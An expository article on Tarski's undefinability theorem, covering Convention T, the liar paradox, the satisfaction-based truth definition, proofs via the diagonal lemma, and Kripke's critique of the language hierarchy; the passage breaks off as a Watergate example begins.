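# Tarski's undefinability theorem and the hierarchy of object languages and metalanguages

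## What did Tarski require of a definition of truth, and how did he meet it?

Tarski's undefinability theorem is the result in mathematical logic that, roughly, no consistent formal language with enough expressive power can define truth for its own sentences. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski (1901–1983) proved it in the early 1930s while trying to give an exact definition of "true sentence" that mathematicians could use without paradox. He avoided the paradoxes by defining truth for one language in a second, richer language, truth for the second in a third, and so on.

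Tarski's main text on truth is a monograph published in Polish in 1933. The German version, *Der Wahrheitsbegriff in den formalisierten Sprachen* (1935) ("The Concept of Truth in Formalized Languages"), adds an eleven-page postscript in which he withdraws one of his original assumptions about the grammar of formal languages. Philosophers mostly know the ideas from a later and much less technical paper, *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944), in which Tarski also answers critics. His project of defining truth had a practical motive. By 1930 logicians had proved important theorems that mention truth, including Gödel's completeness theorem, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006), nobody had defined the notion in terms that the accepted foundations of mathematics allowed.

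### The T-schema and Convention T

Tarski applied the word "true" to sentences rather than to beliefs or propositions, and always to the sentences of a particular language, because a string of words that is true in one language may be false or meaningless in another. He wanted to capture Aristotle's idea that a sentence is true when things are as it describes them. He found the usual slogan, that truth is agreement with reality, too vague to serve as a definition, and looked for a condition that one could check.

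Take the sentence "Snow is white". Anyone who wants to call it true has to talk about it, and to talk about a thing one uses its name and not the thing itself. Grammar points the same way. The subject of "is true" must be a noun or something that works like a noun, so "Snow is white is true" is not a sentence of English. Quotation marks supply the easiest name. A spelling-out will also do ("the three-word sentence whose first word consists of the letters S, N, O, W", and so on), and Tarski prefers names of this kind in his formal work. With a name in hand one can write:

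"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

This is a T-sentence. The left side has a name of the sentence and the right side has the sentence. The general pattern, the T-schema, is

X is true if and only if p,

where a sentence goes in for p and a name of that sentence goes in for X. Tarski counts a definition of truth as adequate if every T-sentence of the language follows from it.

The schema is therefore a test for definitions, not a definition itself. It is not even a sentence, since X and p only mark blanks. Each T-sentence explains what the truth of one sentence consists in, and a full definition would have to be equivalent to all of them joined by "and". For a language with a fixed, finite number of sentences, this can be written out: x is true if and only if x is the first sentence and snow is white, or x is the second sentence and grass is green, and so on. Tarski accepts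 such a list as a correct definition, but most languages of interest have infinitely many sentences, so the list could never be completed.

The monograph argues that truth cannot be defined by the sentence "for every p, 'p' is true if and only if p". On the ordinary reading of quotation marks, 'p' names the sixteenth letter of the alphabet, and one can no more substitute something for the letter inside the marks than for the "w" in "white". Substituting only for the unquoted p gives both "'p' is true if and only if it is snowing" and "'p' is true if and only if it is not snowing", which contradict each other. One can instead treat quotation marks as a function that takes a sentence and returns its name, but Tarski shows that this reading allows a version of the liar paradox that does not use the word "true".

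The monograph states the test in full as Convention T. A formally correct definition of "true sentence" is adequate if two things follow from it:

- (α) every T-sentence of the language in question;
- (β) the statement that only sentences of that language are true.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, formal correctness means that the definition has the form "for all x, x is true if and only if …x…", where "true" does not appear on the right, or is provably equivalent to something of that form. Tarski also used no other semantic word, such as "denotes" or "means", without first defining it.

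Clause α ensures that all definitions satisfying Convention T agree on which sentences are true, because any predicate that passes α applies to a given sentence if and only if p. Directly after stating clause β, Tarski remarks that it is not essential, because anyone with a predicate that passes α can restrict it to sentences and so pass β as well. Corcoran and Weber, in *Tarski's Convention T*, found this remark in both the Polish and German texts. They object that it does not follow, since a requirement can be easy to meet and still be essential. They seem to be right, because a natural notion that Tarski himself uses on the way to truth passes α and yet applies to expressions that are not sentences.

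### The liar paradox and the need for two languages

T-sentences look too trivial to cause harm, and nearly all of them are. The exception is the T-sentence for a liar sentence, one whose content is that it is itself not true. Tarski takes his version from his Warsaw teacher Jan Łukasiewicz. On line 31 of page 347 of the 1944 paper stands a sentence to the effect that the sentence on line 31 of page 347 is not true. Let s be that sentence. Tarski then reasons in three steps:

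1. s is true if and only if the sentence on line 31 of page 347 is not true. (This is the T-sentence for s.)
2. s is the sentence on line 31 of page 347. (One looks at the page.)
3. s is true if and only if s is not true. (Step 2 allows "s" to replace the longer description in step 1.)

Step 3 equates a sentence with its own negation, so it cannot hold. Tarski strongly objected to treating this as a joke. Premises that seem true lead to a falsehood, so at least one of them must be rejected.

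He finds three assumptions behind the argument. The first is that the language is *semantically closed*, meaning that it has names for its own sentences and a truth predicate for them ("x is true", where any of those names can replace "x"), and that its speakers can use it to assert the T-sentence for each sentence. The second is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. The third is that one can state and assert an empirical premise such as step 2.

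The third, an empirical premise, is dispensable. Given any sentence S that begins with the words "Every sentence", we form a new sentence by changing "Every" to "The" and inserting S, in quotation marks, after the word "sentence". We call S applicable if the new sentence is true, and non-applicable if it is false. If S is "Every sentence is non-applicable", the new sentence is 'The sentence "Every sentence is non-applicable" is non-applicable'. By definition, S is applicable if and only if this new sentence is true, and by the T-schema, the new sentence is true if and only if S is non-applicable. S is therefore applicable if and only if it is non-applicable, a contradiction we can derive without checking what is printed on a page. Tarski concedes in a footnote that the sense in which this avoids an empirical premise may not be quite clear. The undefinability theorem later uses arithmetic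 to reach the same end.

Of the two remaining assumptions, closure and ordinary logic, Tarski gives up closure. He thinks the consequences of changing logic in its most elementary parts are too obvious to need spelling out. Giving up closure does science little harm, because physicists and geometers do not need to discuss the truth of sentences in the language that contains them. Tarski is comparing the consequences of the two choices, and he does not show that a weaker logic would be unworkable. His only reply to people who believe there is only one genuine language is that he does not understand their reasons. He treats everyday language, which has no exact rules for what counts as a sentence, as a separate case.

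Once Tarski rules out semantically closed languages, a discussion of truth involves two languages. The *object language* is the one whose sentences are called true or false. The *metalanguage* is the one in which we hold the discussion and define truth. These labels are relative, because a metalanguage becomes the object language when we ask about truth in it.

In the T-schema, p stands for any sentence of the object language. Since the T-sentences belong to the metalanguage, the metalanguage must include the whole object language or at least a translation of it. X stands for a name of a sentence, so the metalanguage must also have a name for every sentence of the object language, along with words for describing how signs combine into expressions. It must have general logical vocabulary too, including "if and only if". In the monograph Tarski also supplies axioms about expressions, including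 a principle of induction which ensures that every expression is a finite string of the listed signs. He requires that truth be introduced only by definition, because a definition adds no new contradiction, whereas a primitive truth predicate with its own axioms might.

This arrangement blocks the derivation at step 1. The truth predicate belongs to the metalanguage, so no sentence of the object language can use it to deny its own truth. A metalanguage sentence sometimes can. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, the predicate applies only to sentences of the object language, so such a sentence is correct, and there is no T-sentence from which to derive a contradiction.

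### From satisfaction to truth

Recursion on sentences alone does not give a definition that passes the test, because compound sentences often have parts that are not sentences. Such a recursion fixes the truth of the simplest sentences, then explains how the truth of a longer sentence depends on that of its parts. This works for "not" and "or". "Not A" is true if A is not true, and "A or B" is true if A is true or B is true. It fails for "every". The sentence "for every x, x is included in x" consists of a quantifier and the formula "x is included in x". In that formula x is a *free* variable, meaning that no quantifier governs it, so the formula is neither true nor false.

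Tarski's solution is to define satisfaction recursively, because satisfaction, unlike truth, applies to formulas such as "x is white". Snow *satisfies* this formula, and coal does not. Tarski then defines truth in terms of satisfaction, so he cannot say that an object satisfies a formula if replacing the variable with the object's name yields a true sentence. That definition would also fail for his main example because, as Corcoran and Weber note, the language has no names for the objects it is about.

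That example is the language of the calculus of classes. Its variables x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on range over classes of individuals. It has four constants, which in modern notation are ¬ ("not"), ∨ ("or"), ∀ ("for every") and ⊆ ("is included in"). One class is included in another if every member of the first is also a member of the second. The simplest formulas have the shape xₖ ⊆ xₗ, and every other formula comes from applying the other three constants to simpler formulas.

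A formula may have one free variable, or two, or fifty, and it would be awkward to have a separate notion of satisfaction for each number. Tarski therefore lets infinite sequences of classes do the satisfying. A sequence f assigns its first class f₁ to x₁, its second class f₂ to x₂, and so on, and the places that match no free variable of the formula make no difference. A sequence f satisfies a formula F if and only if one of these holds:

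1. F is xₖ ⊆ xₗ, and fₖ is included in fₗ.
2. F is ¬G, and f does not satisfy G.
3. F is G ∨ H, and f satisfies G or f satisfies H.
4. F is ∀xₖG, and every sequence that differs from f at most in the k-th place satisfies G.

The fourth clause deals with "every". f satisfies ∀x₁G if and only if G is satisfied whichever class we put in the first place of f, keeping the rest of f fixed.

A sentence is a formula without free variables, so whether a sequence satisfies it does not depend on which classes are in the sequence. Either all sequences satisfy the sentence or none does. Tarski therefore defines x as true if and only if x is a sentence and every infinite sequence of classes satisfies x. He includes the words "x is a sentence" to meet clause β. Without them, the definition would count the formula x₁ ⊆ x₁ as true, because every sequence satisfies it, even though it has a free variable and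 so is not a sentence.

### An example with four classes

Suppose there are just two individuals, a and b. Then there are four classes: the empty class ∅, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. (Tarski's own variables range over the classes of all individuals, of which he takes there to be infinitely many. For a smaller domain he changes nothing in the definition except the supply of classes, and he calls a sentence "correct in the domain" instead of "true". The plain word will do for the example.)

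The sentence "Every class is included in itself" is written ∀x₁(x₁ ⊆ x₁). The first member of any sequence is one of the four classes, and each of the four is included in itself, so by clause 1 every sequence satisfies x₁ ⊆ x₁. Changing the first member of a sequence produces another sequence, which also satisfies x₁ ⊆ x₁. So by clause 4 every sequence satisfies the whole sentence, and it is true.

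"Of any two classes, one is included in the other" is written ∀x₁∀x₂(x₁ ⊆ x₂ ∨ x₂ ⊆ x₁). Only the first two places matter for the part in brackets, and there are 16 ways to fill them. The table shows in which of these pairs one class is included in the other.

| f₁ \ f₂ | ∅ | {a} | {b} | {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {a} | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| {b} | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
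| {a, b} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Two pairs fail, though one would have been enough. If we put {a} in the first place of any sequence and {b} in the second, the resulting sequence does not satisfy the bracketed formula. By clause 4, applied once for each quantifier, no sequence satisfies the sentence, so it is false.

The T-sentences for the two are:

- "∀x₁(x₁ ⊆ x₁)" is true if and only if every class is included in itself.
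- "∀x₁∀x₂(x₁ ⊆ x₂ ∨ x₂ ⊆ x₁)" is true if and only if, of any two classes, one is included in the other.

Both follow from the definition without the information that there are four classes. The sentence quoted in the first is true if and only if every sequence satisfies it. By clause 4, this holds if and only if every sequence satisfies x₁ ⊆ x₁, and by clause 1, if and only if the first member of every sequence is included in itself. Since any class can stand first in some sequence, this holds if and only if every class is included in itself. This last condition is about classes and no longer mentions satisfaction. Tarski gives a similar derivation for a slightly harder sentence but does not formally prove the general claim that all the infinitely many T-sentences follow. Such a proof would have to be given one level further up, in a language for talking about the metalanguage.

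The second sentence also shows why Tarski did not define "true" as "provable". With one individual, there are only two classes, ∅ and {a}, so all four pairs pass and the sentence holds. With two individuals, it fails. Whatever the axioms of the calculus prove holds in domains of every size, so they prove neither this sentence nor its negation. Yet one of the two must be true, and on Tarski's definition exactly one is. The definition gives the meaning of "true" for each sentence, but whether a sentence is true may depend on facts that a definition cannot supply, such as how many individuals there are.

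The demand for formal correctness is still unmet, because the four clauses explain satisfaction for long formulas by satisfaction for shorter ones, so the word being defined appears in its own definition. Tarski removes it with a standard device. He defines f as satisfying F if and only if f stands to F in every relation that obeys the four clauses for all sequences and all formulas. This definition is explicit and uses only logical and mathematical terms, but it quantifies over all relations between formulas and infinite sequences of classes, while the variables of the object language range only over classes. The metalanguage must therefore be, in Tarski's phrase, "essentially richer" than the object language.

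## Why can a language not define truth for its own sentences?

Tarski's metalanguage for the calculus of classes had greater resources than the calculus itself, but a cleverer method might do without them. He had to consider this possibility when he turned to what he called the general theory of classes, a language with variables for individuals, classes of individuals, classes of such classes, and so on through every finite level. The mathematics he allowed himself in 1933 had only these levels. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, satisfaction for this language would have to relate formulas to objects of all levels at once, and no relation within the levels does that. Tarski wondered whether the fault lay in his method or in the notion of truth. With Convention T, he could ask precisely whether any definition can imply all the T-sentences if the metalanguage is no richer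 than the object language. He proved that none can, provided the theory containing the definition is consistent.

The argument is easiest to follow for arithmetic, where most textbooks now present it.

### The theorem for arithmetic

The language of arithmetic has variables for the natural numbers, signs for addition, multiplication, equality and "less than", and the usual logical vocabulary. Every number has a name, called its *numeral*. The numeral for three is 1 + 1 + 1. A formula with one free variable defines a set of numbers if it is true of exactly the members of that set. For example, "for some y, x = y + y" defines the set of even numbers.

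These formulas are about numbers, so they can deal with sentences only if numbers represent the sentences. Gödel did this in his 1931 paper on incompleteness by giving every expression a code, now called its *Gödel number*. One simple scheme numbers the signs and uses those numbers as exponents of successive primes. If "0" is sign 1 and "=" is sign 2, then "0 = 0" has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A number has only one factorization into primes, so one can recover the sentence from 90. In this scheme and others, routine operations on expressions, such as replacing a variable by a numeral, become computable operations on numbers, and for every computable operation there is a formula of arithmetic that defines it.

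The theorem is that **no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic**.

Suppose there were such a formula, True(x). The proof derives a contradiction in four steps:

1. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking formula number n and putting the numeral for n in place of its free variable. If "x is even" had the code 50, then d(50) would be the code of "50 is even". (If n is not the code of a formula with one free variable, let d(n) be 0.) Anyone can compute d, so arithmetic can define it.
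2. Let A(x) be the formula "d(x) is not true", or ¬True(d(x)). By assumption True(x) belongs to arithmetic, so A(x) does too, and it has a code. Call this code k.
3. Put the numeral for k into A(x). The result is the sentence A(k). We made it by putting the numeral for k into formula number k, so its code is d(k).
4. By step 2, A(k) is true if and only if d(k) is not the code of a true sentence. By step 3, d(k) is the code of A(k). So A(k) is true if and only if A(k) is not true.

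So no such formula exists. The sentence A(k) corresponds to the liar sentence on line 31 of Tarski's page, but we find out which sentence A(k) refers to by calculating rather than by looking at a page.

The first three steps do not depend on any property of truth. With any formula B(x) in place of "x is not true", the same construction produces a sentence equivalent to "B holds of this sentence's code". This result is the *diagonal lemma*. Its proof is short, but logicians often complain that it explains little. Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, collects several of these complaints, including Vann McGee's remark that the lemma "has a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone". Salehi also shows that the lemma, in the form that concerns truth rather than provability, is equivalent to Tarski's theorem. The proof above derives the theorem from the lemma.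 For the converse, let B(x) be any formula. By Tarski's theorem, "not B(x)" does not define truth, so it must fail to match truth for some sentence θ: either θ is true and B holds of its code, or θ is false and B does not. In both cases θ is equivalent to "B holds of the code of θ", as the lemma requires.

So any other proof of Tarski's theorem also yields a new proof of the lemma. Salehi reviews one based on Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the least number not definable in fewer than twenty words" itself defines that number in fewer than twenty words. If arithmetic could define truth, it could also express "the formula with code x defines the number y", and so "y is the least number that no formula shorter than N signs defines". Such a number exists because only finitely many formulas are that short, which Salehi ensures by restricting how variables are written. But the formula that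 defines it can itself be shorter than N signs, which is a contradiction. If ℓ is the length of the formula with a variable in place of N, Salehi sets N to 6ℓ, and the finished formula has only 24 + 5ℓ signs. Salehi never mentions the diagonal lemma in the proof, but grants that whether it really avoids circularity is debatable.

### Tarski's own version

Tarski's Theorem I of 1933 is about what a theory can prove. The theory is the general theory of classes together with axioms about its own expressions, and the theorem has two parts:

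- (a) However one defines the symbol "Tr" in this theory, the theory proves the negation of at least one T-sentence.
- (b) If the theory is consistent, no definition it can give of "Tr" satisfies Convention T.

The proof applies the diagonal lemma to "x is not Tr". This gives a sentence L for which the theory proves that L holds if and only if L is not Tr. That result is logically equivalent to the negation of the T-sentence for L, "L is Tr if and only if L", so the theory refutes this T-sentence, which proves part (a). A theory that also proved the T-sentence would be inconsistent, which proves part (b).

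This version requires the theory to be consistent, but it does not require the axioms to be true or even the sentences to have truth values. The semantic version follows from it, and Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, derive it this way using the proof assistant Lean 4. They first show that no consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove all the T-sentences for any one formula. They then apply this result to the set of all true sentences of arithmetic. This set is consistent and proves exactly the sentences that are true, so no formula defines arithmetical truth.

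Salehi (2022), in *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, proves that the T-sentences for any formula contradict even Robinson's arithmetic, a weak theory with no principle of induction. He also shows that the theorem fails for a language that has addition, no multiplication, and a sign for the operation that takes the code of a sentence to the code of its negation. A computer can decide which sentences of this language are true, and Salehi uses this to build truth into the coding. He replaces a sentence's ordinary code c with 2c if the sentence is true and with 2c + 1 if it is false. Every T-sentence then holds with "x is even" as the truth predicate. No liar sentence appears, because this language cannot define the operation d for the new codes. This method does not work for the full language of arithmetic, because no computer program can decide which of its sentences are true.

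### A shorter proof for satisfaction

If the question is about satisfaction instead of truth, most of this machinery becomes unnecessary. Enayat (2026), in *Tarskian Truth Theories over Set Theory*, sets out a proof of two lines. Take any structure, with numbers, sets or anything else as its objects, and let each formula φ(x) with one free variable have some object of the structure as its code. The codes may be as arbitrary as one likes. Suppose a formula S(x, y) of the language defined satisfaction, so that for every φ and every object y,

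S(code of φ, y) if and only if φ(y).

Let R(x) be the formula "not S(x, x)", and let r be its code. Then S(r, r) holds if and only if R(r) does, by the assumption about S. But R(r) holds if and only if S(r, r) does not, by the definition of R.

Enayat points out that the proof resembles Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. He learned the proof from a book by Roman Kossak, who credits it to James Schmerl, and found a similar one in lecture notes by Saul Kripke.

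The longer proof for truth uses the same idea. Every number in arithmetic has a numeral, so we could use a truth predicate to define satisfaction. A number m would satisfy a formula if substituting the numeral for m into the formula gave a true sentence. With S defined this way, R(x) is the formula A(x) of step 2. The proof needs the coding and the operation d only to get from truth to satisfaction.

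In some structures, a formula that refers directly to a particular object can define truth, but no such formula can define satisfaction. Enayat gives the example of structures that consist of all sets formed up to some stage beyond the first infinite one. The codes of the sentences true in such a structure form a set t that is itself an object in the structure. If we may refer to t directly, the formula "x is a member of t" defines truth. The liar paradox does not return, because t need not have a name in the language, and the sentences that have codes do not refer to it. Satisfaction remains undefinable even if we may refer to t, because the formula R may then refer to t too, and the two-line proof still applies.

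### Truth and provability

Provability, unlike truth, can be defined in arithmetic. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones by a fixed rule, and one can check such a list without understanding it. This check is a computation on the sentences' codes, so arithmetic has a formula Prov(x) that is true of exactly the codes of the sentences that a given theory proves.

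Tarski derives incompleteness from this contrast in *Truth and Proof* (1969). Arithmetic can define the set of provable sentences but not the set of true ones, so the two sets differ. If the theory is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, then some true sentence must have no proof in the theory.

This argument does not identify such a sentence, but applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable" produces one, a sentence G that is true if and only if the theory does not prove G. If the theory proved G, then G would be false, but a sound theory proves no falsehoods. So the theory does not prove G, which makes G true. It does not prove the negation of G either, because that negation is false. The same construction with "not true" gave a contradiction, which showed that the truth predicate could not exist, but no contradiction arises here because a true sentence need not be provable.

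"Without a proof" here means without a proof in that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against reading the result as a claim that some truths are absolutely unprovable, since one can always add G as an axiom. The enlarged theory then has its own provability formula and a new unprovable truth. A sound theory of arithmetic with no unprovable truths would prove exactly the true sentences, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines that set. Tarski notes that in some weaker subjects, such as elementary geometry and the elementary algebra of real numbers, the provable sentences are exactly the true ones.

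Gödel saw the contrast between truth and provability before Tarski did. Murawski (2014), in *Na marginesie artykułu prof. Adama Nowaczyka „Zrozumieć Tarskiego”*, a Polish commentary on Tarski's monograph, holds that this contrast led Gödel to incompleteness. Gödel explained the undefinability of truth in letters of 1931, including one to the set theorist Ernst Zermelo, but did not publish it. In print he avoided the word "true", which Murawski attributes to fear of a hostile reception from David Hilbert's followers, who dominated work on the foundations of mathematics.

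In a footnote that Murawski quotes, Tarski credits the method of proof to Gödel and reports that he added Theorem I and its sketched proof after the manuscript had gone to press. The version he had presented in Warsaw on 21 March 1931 contained only conjectures in the same direction. According to Murawski, Tarski nevertheless stressed that he had obtained the result independently of Gödel. That claim needs some qualification, because Tarski writes in the same footnote that his conjectures rested partly on a short announcement by Gödel. Gödel knew the result first, but Tarski was the first to publish it and to say exactly what a definition of truth would have to achieve.

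### What a language can still define

The theorem concerns a single truth predicate for all sentences of a language. A language can often define truth for large classes of its sentences, as the set theorist Azriel Levy showed for the language of set theory. He sorted formulas by their unbounded quantifiers, which range over all sets rather than only the members of a given set. A Σₙ formula begins with n alternating blocks of these quantifiers, starting with "there is", and has only bounded quantifiers after them. As Enayat states the result, Levy showed that for each n set theory has a formula that defines truth for the Σₙ sentences, and that from n = 1 upwards this formula is itself Σₙ.

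Set theory can define truth for Σₙ sentences in stages. Whether a formula with only bounded quantifiers is true of certain sets depends only on those sets, their members, the members of their members and so on. These all fit into one set, and set theory can define satisfaction within any given set. A Σ₁ sentence has the form "there is an x such that φ(x)", where φ has only bounded quantifiers, and it is true if some x satisfies φ. Each further block of quantifiers in the sentence requires another block in the definition. One can therefore write down a truth predicate for any particular n, such as 5 or 500, and every sentence of set theory is covered by one of these predicates, but no single formula has enough quantifiers to cover every sentence.

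The liar argument fails against a predicate of this kind. We can build A(k) as before, but with truth for Σₙ sentences in place of truth. Negation turns an initial "there is" into "for every", so A(k) is not a Σₙ sentence and the predicate does not apply to its code. A(k) states exactly this, so it is true and no contradiction follows.

Arithmetic has partial truth predicates too. Murawski notes that defining one takes only as many quantifiers as the sentences it covers, and that a truth predicate for all arithmetical sentences requires a stronger language, such as one that can also refer to sets of numbers. Saitou and Noguchi have not yet checked the arithmetical result by computer.

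Another approach, taken by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), is to replace truth with probability and require slightly less than the T-schema. They add a symbol Prob to a language that contains arithmetic, so that its sentences can mention the probabilities of sentences, and consider functions P that assign probabilities to all sentences of the enlarged language in accordance with the usual laws. Their reflection scheme requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, that if a < P(φ) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < Prob(φ) < b". They prove that for any consistent theory in the original language, some P satisfies the scheme and gives the theory's axioms probability 1. The liar then has a probabilistic counterpart. For any rational number p between 0 and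 1, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "Prob(G) < p". If P(G) were below p, the scheme would give "Prob(G) < p" probability 1, and hence G as well, which contradicts P(G) < p. If P(G) were above p, the scheme would give "Prob(G) > p" probability 1 and G probability 0, also a contradiction. So P(G) is exactly p. This is consistent with the scheme because the scheme covers only open intervals. P assigns probability 1 to Prob(G) being as close to p as one likes, but not to its being on a particular side of p. Because Prob is a new basic symbol, the result does not define truth, or even probability, in the original language. The proof shows that a suitable P exists without giving a way to compute it. Nor can P assign probability 1 both to the laws of probability for Prob and to the scheme stated as a single general sentence. If it did, the argument about G could be carried out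 inside the language, and P would assign probability 1 to "Prob(G) = p". It would then have to give G, which is equivalent to "Prob(G) < p", probability 0 instead of p.

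## How does a hierarchy of languages avoid the liar paradox, and what does it cost?

Tarski's theorem shows that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. A stronger language may be able to define truth for the first, and a third language may define it for the second. Tarski mentions this hierarchy only briefly in 1944. Saul Kripke describes it more fully, and then criticizes it, in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975).

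The lowest language, L₀, could be the language of arithmetic. It can describe its own sentences by means of codes, but it has no truth predicate. L₁ contains L₀ and adds a predicate "true₁" for the sentences of L₀. L₂ contains L₁ and adds "true₂" for the sentences of L₁, and so on:

- L₀: 2 + 2 = 4.
- L₁: "2 + 2 = 4" is true₁.
- L₂: "'2 + 2 = 4' is true₁" is true₂.

L₀ cannot express the liar sentence, because it has no predicate for its own truth. By the diagonal lemma, L₁ does have a sentence S equivalent to "S is not true₁". But S contains "true₁", so it is not a sentence of L₀, and only sentences of L₀ can be true₁. S is therefore not true₁, which makes it correct, and Convention T does not require a T-sentence for it in L₁. The T-sentence for S belongs to L₂. It is "S is true₂ if and only if S is not true₁", and both sides hold.

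S still refers to itself. Tarski proved only that a classical language cannot contain its own truth predicate. Such a language can still have sentences about its own sentences, as Kripke points out in correcting some critics who thought Tarski had banned self-reference.

### Why the higher language must be richer

L₁ could take "true₁" as a new basic word, but Tarski wanted to define it, which requires a metalanguage essentially richer than the object language.

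In arithmetic, every number has a numeral, so one can state Tarski's recursive clauses directly for sentences. A set of codes obeys the clauses if it contains the code of an equation exactly when the two sides are equal, the code of "not A" exactly when it lacks the code of A, the code of "for every x, A(x)" exactly when it contains the code of A(n) for every numeral n, and so on. Only one set of sentence codes obeys them, and a sentence is true if its code is in that set. This definition needs a variable for sets of numbers, but ordinary arithmetic has variables only for numbers. A single number can code a finite set, but the set of true sentences is infinite. Second-order arithmetic has variables for sets of numbers, so it can define truth for arithmetic, as Enayat notes.

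Set theory can define truth for second-order arithmetic, which cannot define its own. The natural numbers and all sets of them form a structure that is itself a set, and set theory can define satisfaction for any such structure. It cannot define truth for its own language in this way, because the variables of that language range over all sets and there is no set of all sets. The Kelley–Morse theory of classes, which also has variables for collections too large to be sets, can define truth for set theory.

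For languages with a hierarchy of types, Tarski says that a metalanguage is essentially richer if it has variables of higher type than any in the object language, though he admits that a general definition of essential richness is hard to give. A larger vocabulary for describing sentences is not enough, because codes can usually replace it. If the metalanguage is not essentially richer, one can usually translate it into the object language so that assertible sentences remain assertible. A definition of truth in the metalanguage would then give one in the object language, and the liar paradox would return. Tarski also holds that essential richness is sufficient for defining truth.

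In 1933 this condition ruled out a truth definition for the general theory of classes, which already has variables of every finite type, the only types Tarski then allowed. He dropped this restriction in the 1935 postscript. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now accepted either set theory or *transfinite* types, which come after all the finite ones and whose objects are classes of objects of lower types. Either is enough to define truth for the general theory of classes, so the obstacle of 1933 came partly from his restriction to finite types. The undefinability theorem still holds in a more general form, which says that a metalanguage can define truth for a language only if the metalanguage has a higher order, or height in the series of types. Truth for any language in the extended series can therefore be defined in a higher one, but no single language can define truth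 for all the others.

### Truth as a basic notion with axioms

When a metalanguage is not essentially richer than its object language, Tarski says we can instead add "true" as an undefined word and state axioms for it. He sees nothing essentially wrong with this, though he prefers a definition.

Enayat studies such axioms over ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for sets). The sentences they apply to can include a name for any set, so the axioms can state Tarski's recursive clauses for truth instead of satisfaction. For example, "There is an x such that A(x)" is true if and only if A(a) is true for some set a.

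The axioms yield the T-sentence for each particular sentence of set theory. They do not apply to sentences that contain "true", so the theory belongs at the level of L₁.

Stanisław Krajewski proved that these axioms are *conservative* over ZF, which means that ZF alone can prove every sentence of set theory they help to prove. Tarski's worry that axioms for truth might add a contradiction therefore doesn't apply in this case. If these axioms did add one, they would help to prove "0 = 1", and ZF alone would then prove it too.

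Adding the single sentence "all theorems of ZF are true" changes the result. The theory then proves that ZF has a model, a structure in which all of its axioms hold. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove this itself, because any theory with a model is consistent and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency.

The sentence "all axioms of ZF are true" has no such effect. Enayat shows that the theory with this addition is still conservative. Each step of a proof leads from truths to truths, but concluding that all theorems are true requires induction on the length of proofs, applied to a statement that contains "true". The induction available in ZF covers only statements of set theory. ZF's separation principle forms the subset of a given set whose members meet some condition, and extending it to conditions that contain "true" provides the missing induction.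 This extension is also conservative by itself, but together with "all axioms of ZF are true" it proves that ZF is consistent. A truth predicate therefore adds no theorems of set theory merely by obeying Tarski's clauses, but it does add some when one can also use it to reason about all proofs at once.

### No top, and perhaps no bottom

In a hierarchy, the single word "true" becomes a series of predicates, "true₁", "true₂", "true₃" and so on, each with its own definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* calls this a standard objection, because the ordinary word has no such layers. It replies that one can keep a single concept of truth by formalizing every theory in a first-order language and defining truth for that language once, in a partly informal metalanguage. As the article acknowledges, this concept does not apply to sentences of the metalanguage,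 so the reply leaves much of the objection unanswered.

The hierarchy also prevents anyone from making a claim about truth at all levels at once. Kripke starts from "Snow is white", calls that sentence true, then calls the resulting statement true, and so on. Each statement belongs to some finite level, but calling them all true requires a language above every finite level, and this language needs another above it. In 1975 Kripke complained that the literature had defined Tarski's hierarchy only for finite levels. He thought that defining the first transfinite level was perhaps not too difficult, but that higher levels were harder. Even with transfinite levels, no language covers the whole hierarchy, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a language would be semantically closed and therefore inconsistent. A law such as "in every language of the hierarchy, valid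 inferences lead from truths to truths" therefore cannot be stated at any level.

Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if its truth value can be settled by tracing it back to sentences that do not mention truth. "This sentence is true" is not paradoxical, but it is ungrounded, because checking it only leads back to the same sentence. Kripke observes that the hierarchy does not obviously exclude ungrounded sentences. Arithmetic can define truth for Σ₁ sentences with a formula that is itself Σ₁, so it contains a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is a true Σ₁ sentence".

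Kripke also reported that one can build a chain of languages that descends forever, in which L₀ contains a truth predicate for L₁, L₁ contains one for L₂, and so on. Several writers assumed that he had obtained the chain from the compactness theorem, which would bring in *non-standard* models, with extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. In *Ungroundedness in Tarskian Languages* (2019), he explains that his hierarchy is a standard model. He had used a 1968 paper by Harrison on pseudo-well-orderings, which descend forever, though no comparatively simple definition picks out a descending sequence.

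Kripke adds that a paradox due to Stephen Yablo later became a key to interpreting this result. Yablo imagines an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. If one were true, all the later ones would be untrue. But then the next sentence would be correct about those after it, and so both true and untrue. Hence none of the sentences is true, which makes the first one true after all. Each sentence refers only to later ones, never to itself, as in a descending hierarchy. A consistent hierarchy of this kind must therefore be unable to express the whole list. The rule that a language may be used to describe truth only in lower languages does not by itself ensure that there is a lowest one.

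### Dean and Nixon

These drawbacks matter little to a mathematician who needs to define truth for only one formal language at a time, but Kripke's best-known objection concerns everyday speech. His examples come from the Watergate scandal, which forced US President Richard Nixon to resign in 1974.

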